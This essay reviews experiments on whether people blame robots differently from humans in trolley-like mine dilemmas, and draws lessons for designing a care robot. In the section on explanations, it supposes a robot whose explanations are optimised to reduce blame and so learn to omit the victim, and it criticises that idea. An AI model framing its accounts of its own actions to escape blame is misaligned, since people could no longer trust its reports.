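A robot can have some of these abilities without the others, and different jobs need different ones. Winfield's consequence engine covers only decisions and actions. If Ann called a robot that used only this engine careless, it could not understand or answer the complaint.

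On Malle's account, norms are more than goals because they involve other people's expectations and often require things a person would rather not do. There are also many norms, and which ones apply depends on the setting, so Malle thinks it would be pointless to program them all in advance. He suggests that a robot could learn them from novels, conversations and people's corrections, much as a child does. Language models have since learned from huge amounts of text, but that text doesn't include corrections from the residents of a particular care home.

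### A repairman, a robot and a runaway train

Psychologists have repeatedly tested whether people hold robots to human norms. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported the first comparison of people's moral judgments about humans and robots. In two online experiments with 316 people in total, participants read about a train in a coal mine that had lost its brakes and steering and was about to kill the four miners on board. Either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" was at a switch that could divert the train to a side rail, where it would kill one miner. The repairman or robot either diverted the train or did nothing.

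Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the repairman. They blamed the repairman considerably more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for diverting it, according to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*.

Later experiments used the same story or a variant in which the agent opens a chute, dropping a heavy cart onto the track. This saves the four miners, but one worker dies. In the table, higher numbers mean more blame. The first three rows come from Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, and the last two from *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021).

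| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, switch, with pictures | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| US, chute, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| US, chute, with pictures | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Japan, switch, text only | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Japan and US, chute, text only | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, choosing to act raises blame more for the human than for the robot. In the first three rows, this is mostly because people blame a robot less than a human for acting. In the last two, people blame the two about equally for acting but blame the robot more for doing nothing.

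Part of the explanation may be that some people refuse to blame a robot at all. They say it has no moral compass or only follows its program, and they often set the blame slider to zero. The first three rows include these people, and the last two leave them out. If a third of the participants in the first row had answered zero, the averages among the rest would have been 36 for the robot that acted and 47 for the one that didn't. Most people do blame robots, though. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) contrasts this with the view among philosophers that blaming robots is patently absurd.

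The effect is small. Malle and Scheutz did not find it in another experiment with 941 people, and neither of their chute results reaches the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test. Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants in which the average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### The robot's appearance

The robot in the rows with pictures looked mechanical. Malle and Scheutz gave other participants the same text with a picture of a humanoid robot, and their blame followed a pattern that resembled the one for a human. In the switch story, participants blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for doing nothing than for acting, but they blamed the humanoid 10.3 points less for doing nothing than for acting. The difference between the two robots was not statistically significant when they were compared directly.

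If a designer used these averages to program a robot to do whatever earned it less blame, a mechanical-looking robot would divert the train and a human-looking one would let four people die. The miners' situation would be the same in both cases, which is another reason not to score a robot's choices by blame.

A University of Helsinki study, described in Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, found a different effect of appearance. People who read about trolley-like dilemmas considered a decision less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot made the same one. A human-like body may therefore lead people to judge a robot by human standards, or to rate its decisions as less ethical than those of either a human or an ordinary machine. Designers can't assume that ratings collected for one robot will apply to another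 with a different body.

Most of this evidence comes from written stories. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions*, people instead talked with a real humanoid robot head about everyday dilemmas and the trolley problem. The paper cautions that its results may not be comparable with those of online studies.

### Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues expected norms to vary between cultures more than blame does, because blame depends on how people reason about causes and intentions. In their chute experiment, they analysed answers from 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States. This is the percentage in each country who thought that opening the chute was permissible:

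| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| United States | 56.8% | 54.8% |

The Japanese participants permitted more from a robot than from a human, while the Americans made no clear distinction. Both groups blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, although the American difference was not significant by itself. Fewer Japanese participants (18.7%) than Americans (25.1%) rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment.

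However, the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of almost 37. Some of the apparent difference between countries could therefore be generational. A designer can't learn much from either group about the residents of a care home.

### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 found

The claim that people apply different norms to robots has held up less well than the claim that they blame robots differently. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, summarise thirteen studies that Malle and colleagues published in 2025. In these studies, people applied similar norms to humans and robots in trolley-like dilemmas, but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing.

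In their own experiment, Chen and Xie gave the mine story to 1,002 American adults. For both the repairman and the robot, 71.1% said that diverting the train was permissible. More people thought that the robot should divert it (78.7%, against 73.1% for the repairman), but chance could explain that gap.

Chen and Xie describe the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner". Malle and Scheutz had found that this wording, which draws attention to the victim, eliminated the difference in blame. It may also have hidden a difference in norms, though the thirteen earlier studies suggest that any such difference was small.

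Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no difference between humans and machines even in blame. People blamed both more for breaking a norm than for following one, and to the same extent. This result would fit with Malle's studies if people treat humans and machines alike when it is clear who broke a norm, but have more sympathy for a human who can't bring themselves to act in a dilemma, where either choice breaks one.

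Outside the mine, people sometimes have special rules for robots. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, even when the causes and results are identical. They do allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. Wasielewska reviews three studies in *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* and also concludes that taking away someone's autonomy is less acceptable from a robot. If Ann refuses a dose, a robot programmed to do what people allow a human nurse to do could therefore go further than people would accept from a robot.

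Rescue is another exception. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 people in which an agent had to save either one innocent victim or the two people who had caused the accident. People judged a robot more favourably if it saved the innocent victim. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. So a robot's program should not assume that people always want it to save the greatest number.

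Some people would rather a machine didn't make moral decisions at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found this aversion across nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. A care robot can respect this preference by calling a nurse, but only when there is time.

### Judging the robot or its programmers

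People's answers also depend on whether they are thinking about the robot or the people who made it. Chen and Xie told some participants that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and asked others what the engineers should program it to do.

| Whose choice people judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| The repairman's | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| The robot's | 71.1% | 78.7% |
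| The robot's, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers', in programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to sacrifice the single miner. The clearest gap is between the 78.7% who thought the robot should divert the train and the 65.3% who thought engineers should program it to do so. The differences between the results for the engineers and those for the repairman are on the edge of statistical significance.

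Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Both objections are reasonable. Engineers could address the first by writing a narrower rule. But if people object to the delegation itself, no rule will help, and the company should leave the decision to a person.

Designers could take any of three standards from the experiment: what people want from a human, from a robot, or from someone programming a robot. The standard for programmers fits a designer's situation best, because a designer writes a policy in advance and has time to think about it. In the mine story, about two-thirds of people favour diverting the train under each standard, so a designer who followed the majority would write the same rule whichever one they chose. If opinion were more evenly divided,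 a shift of 13 percentage points could reverse the majority.

Designers must also decide which people to ask, since norms differ between Japan and the United States and votes on driverless cars differ between regions. Even within one care home, relatives and staff might want a more cautious robot than the residents do, and the company's lawyers may want one that never touches anyone.

### When doing nothing is not neutral

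In the mine experiments, people generally blamed a human less for doing nothing than for killing one person to save four. The same was true of robots in the Japanese switch experiment and the joint chute experiment. A program that minimised blame would therefore always leave the chute shut, even though about half of the participants thought the robot could permissibly open it. In the Japanese switch experiment, 64.7% of participants thought the robot could permissibly divert the train, but participants still blamed it more for doing so than for doing nothing.

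People sometimes blame a person more for holding back than for acting. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study of a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but risk a child's life. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents similarly for either choice. This is possibly because carrying out the mission is a pilot's job, so people expect a pilot to justify cancelling it.

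People's expectations of a care robot also depend on its job. A visitor who froze on seeing Ben heading for the glass might be forgiven, but if the home bought the robot to prevent accidents, the residents would be entitled to treat standing by as a failure to do that job. The program needs to be told what the robot is for because this can't be inferred from the physical movements.

It isn't obvious which movement counts as doing nothing. A robot rolling down the corridor could carry on or stop, and stopping might block Ben's only dry path. Lindner and colleagues' test for avoidable harm replaces steps in a plan with empty actions, so somebody has to decide what the robot does during an empty action. That decision is easy for a robot standing still, but not for one carrying hot soup past a crowd.

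### Whether people want an explanation

Malle includes communication in moral competence because people expect one another to justify, excuse and apologise for what they do. There is less evidence that they expect the same from robots. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people blame robots more than humans for doing nothing because they can easily imagine why a human would hesitate, but find it hard to imagine a robot's reasons. If so, a robot that explained its reasons should get less of this extra blame.

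But an explanation can also increase blame, as it did when a robot sounded uncertain about a moral dilemma. Wording matters too, as the effect of the phrase "toward the single miner" shows. People might judge a robot differently depending on whether it said that it "switched the train onto the side rail" or "directed the train toward the single miner", even if both statements were true.

A company that judged a robot's explanations by how much they reduced blame would soon learn to leave the victim out of them. A better test is whether people who hear an explanation can predict what the robot will do next time. If Ben learns that the robot stepped in front of him because there was broken glass on the floor, he should be able to predict that it won't do so when the floor is clear.

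### Reading character from a robot's acts

When people judge one another, a good deed can partly make up for a harm. Johnson and Ahn attributed this to what people infer about each other's character. A program that copied these judgments would assume that people interpret a robot's acts in the same way.

Some evidence supports this assumption. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human*, told people different backstories about robots and humans that had done something wrong. People attributed more moral knowledge to robots with emotional backstories than to other robots. Malle and Scheutz asked people how much they would trust and rely on the agent at the switch, and how intelligent and well liked it seemed. People rated agents that diverted the train higher than agents that did nothing, so they draw conclusions about a robot from what it does.

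Those ratings also show that the same choice can increase both blame and trust. People blamed the human more for diverting the train but also found the human more trustworthy for it. A program that learned only from blame would learn to avoid the choice that made people trust the human more.

The evidence against the assumption is that Komatsu and colleagues' participants doubted that robots can feel. On a ten-point scale, they rated robots fairly high on abilities such as memory and self-control (7.28 in Japan and 5.96 in the United States), but low on the ability to feel fear, pain or joy (3.45 and 2.17). People who think a robot can't feel guilty have no reason to treat its good deeds as signs of remorse, though they may still conclude that it is careful or careless.

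None of these experiments tested offsetting directly. Researchers could repeat Johnson and Ahn's litter story with a robot. If the order of the two acts stopped mattering, that would suggest the human pattern depends on signs of remorse. Until someone runs this experiment, designers have little reason to write a program that assumes people will give a robot credit for its good deeds.

A robot's act is better evidence of how others like it will behave than a human's act is. If the care robot shoves Ann, every robot with the same software would probably do the same in that situation, so people would be right to distrust all of them. But after a software update, a robot's past behaviour may be very weak evidence of what it will do next. People who judge a robot as they judge a neighbour could be too slow to distrust the other robots, and too slow to forgive one that engineers have repaired.

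### Norms, trust and the people nearby

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers thinks that norms matter because they let people cooperate. *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016) begins with a road where everyone may drive anywhere. Each driver has to go slowly in case another car comes straight at them. If everybody keeps to the right, they can all drive faster and more safely. Similarly, people who can rely on rules against killing, stealing and lying can spend less effort protecting themselves.

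This works only if people trust one another to follow the rules, so they look for signals that someone is a reliable partner. A driver who comes to a complete stop at a junction shows the others that they will get their turn. Kuipers applies this to a self-driving car in a narrow street where a child might run out. The car can't rule out having to choose between the child and its passengers, but it can make an accident less likely by driving slowly and responding visibly to signs of pedestrians. If an accident happens anyway, people are more likely to accept that the car couldn't have avoided it.

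Kuipers also uses trust to explain why a surgeon shouldn't kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. If this became accepted practice, people would avoid hospitals. If 10,000 people skipped a routine examination as a result, and one in 1,000 of them died of a cancer it would have found (invented numbers), ten people would die to save a net four. Kuipers conjectures that people consider such effects without realising it when they answer trolley problems. That would fit Chen and Xie's finding that people become stricter when they think about programming, since a program is a policy that others will learn about.

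A consequence engine that predicts only ten seconds ahead will miss this kind of harm. Designers could add a penalty for lost trust, but its size would be hard to estimate. A rule against using one resident to help another may protect trust more reliably.

But an unfair norm can also make people predictable. If everyone in a town knew that the rich go first at every junction, traffic would be orderly. Signals can also mislead, because a company could make its robot slow down noticeably near people without improving its ability to see them.

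Kuipers's account also depends on the people around the robot. Winfield's simulated human walked straight ahead whatever the robot did, but real people react to robots and may not treat them as partners. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), a study of reactions to robot abuse, some participants dismissed moral concern because the robot was "just a machine". *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) found that people discussed the abuse of a six-legged robot mainly as a matter of property. When the robot looked human, they talked more about what the abuse revealed about the abuser.

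Although these were opinions about abuse rather than observations of people with a robot in a corridor, the designers shouldn't assume that everyone will give way to the robot or leave it alone. If it always stops when a person is within a metre, anyone can trap it by standing in a doorway, and Ann won't get her painkiller. People who block a nurse can expect an angry reaction, which helps to enforce the norm, but people who block a robot may face no consequences. The robot therefore needs a way to ask for room and to call staff if nobody moves.

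### Doing what people expect or what is right

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) points out that tests of how closely an AI system's moral verdicts match human ones implicitly treat human consensus as the standard of what is morally sound.

Language models can distinguish what people would do from what they should do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on stories in which someone witnesses an assault, burglary or fraud committed by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. For each story, the researchers asked whether reporting the crime was right, whether people would report it, and whether the model itself would. The models nearly always judged reporting to be right, but predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to them. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgments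 of what was right.

The researchers regard this as a possible source of misalignment, because the models understand loyalty but don't act on it. That conclusion is doubtful, because the culprit was the witness's brother or friend and the model had no such tie. If the care robot sees a popular nurse pocketing Ann's painkillers, it may correctly predict that her colleagues would keep quiet. But the robot has no friendship with the nurse to weigh against Ann's pain, and Ann would presumably want it to report the theft.

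Even so, designers have serious reasons to make a robot do what people expect. The residents have to live with it, and they didn't choose its designers as moral authorities. A designer who overrides residents' expectations on moral grounds may be acting on prejudice, and one mistaken principle could affect thousands of homes. Those expectations may also reflect knowledge that the designers lack, and residents don't need a moral theory to justify wanting the robot to knock before it enters.

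The case for doing what is right rather than what people expect is strongest when their expectations rest on a bias or a misunderstanding about the robot. For example, residents might expect a robot to serve a retired judge before a retired cleaner. People might also excuse a robot for ignoring a fall because they wrongly think it can't see well.

If people's expectations conflict, the rule "do what people expect" doesn't determine what the robot should do. Somebody has to decide whether Ann's wishes count for more than her daughter's, or the residents' for more than the public's, and that decision is itself a judgment about what is right.

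A robot that aims to do what is right still has to predict what people expect, because their expectations change the results of its actions. Suppose the robot has always stopped a metre from Ben. If it then steps into his path, the surprise could double the risk of knocking him over. In the original example, doubling that risk was enough to make calling out the better choice. The staff could reduce the risk by showing residents beforehand that the robot sometimes steps in front of people, and what it does just before it moves.
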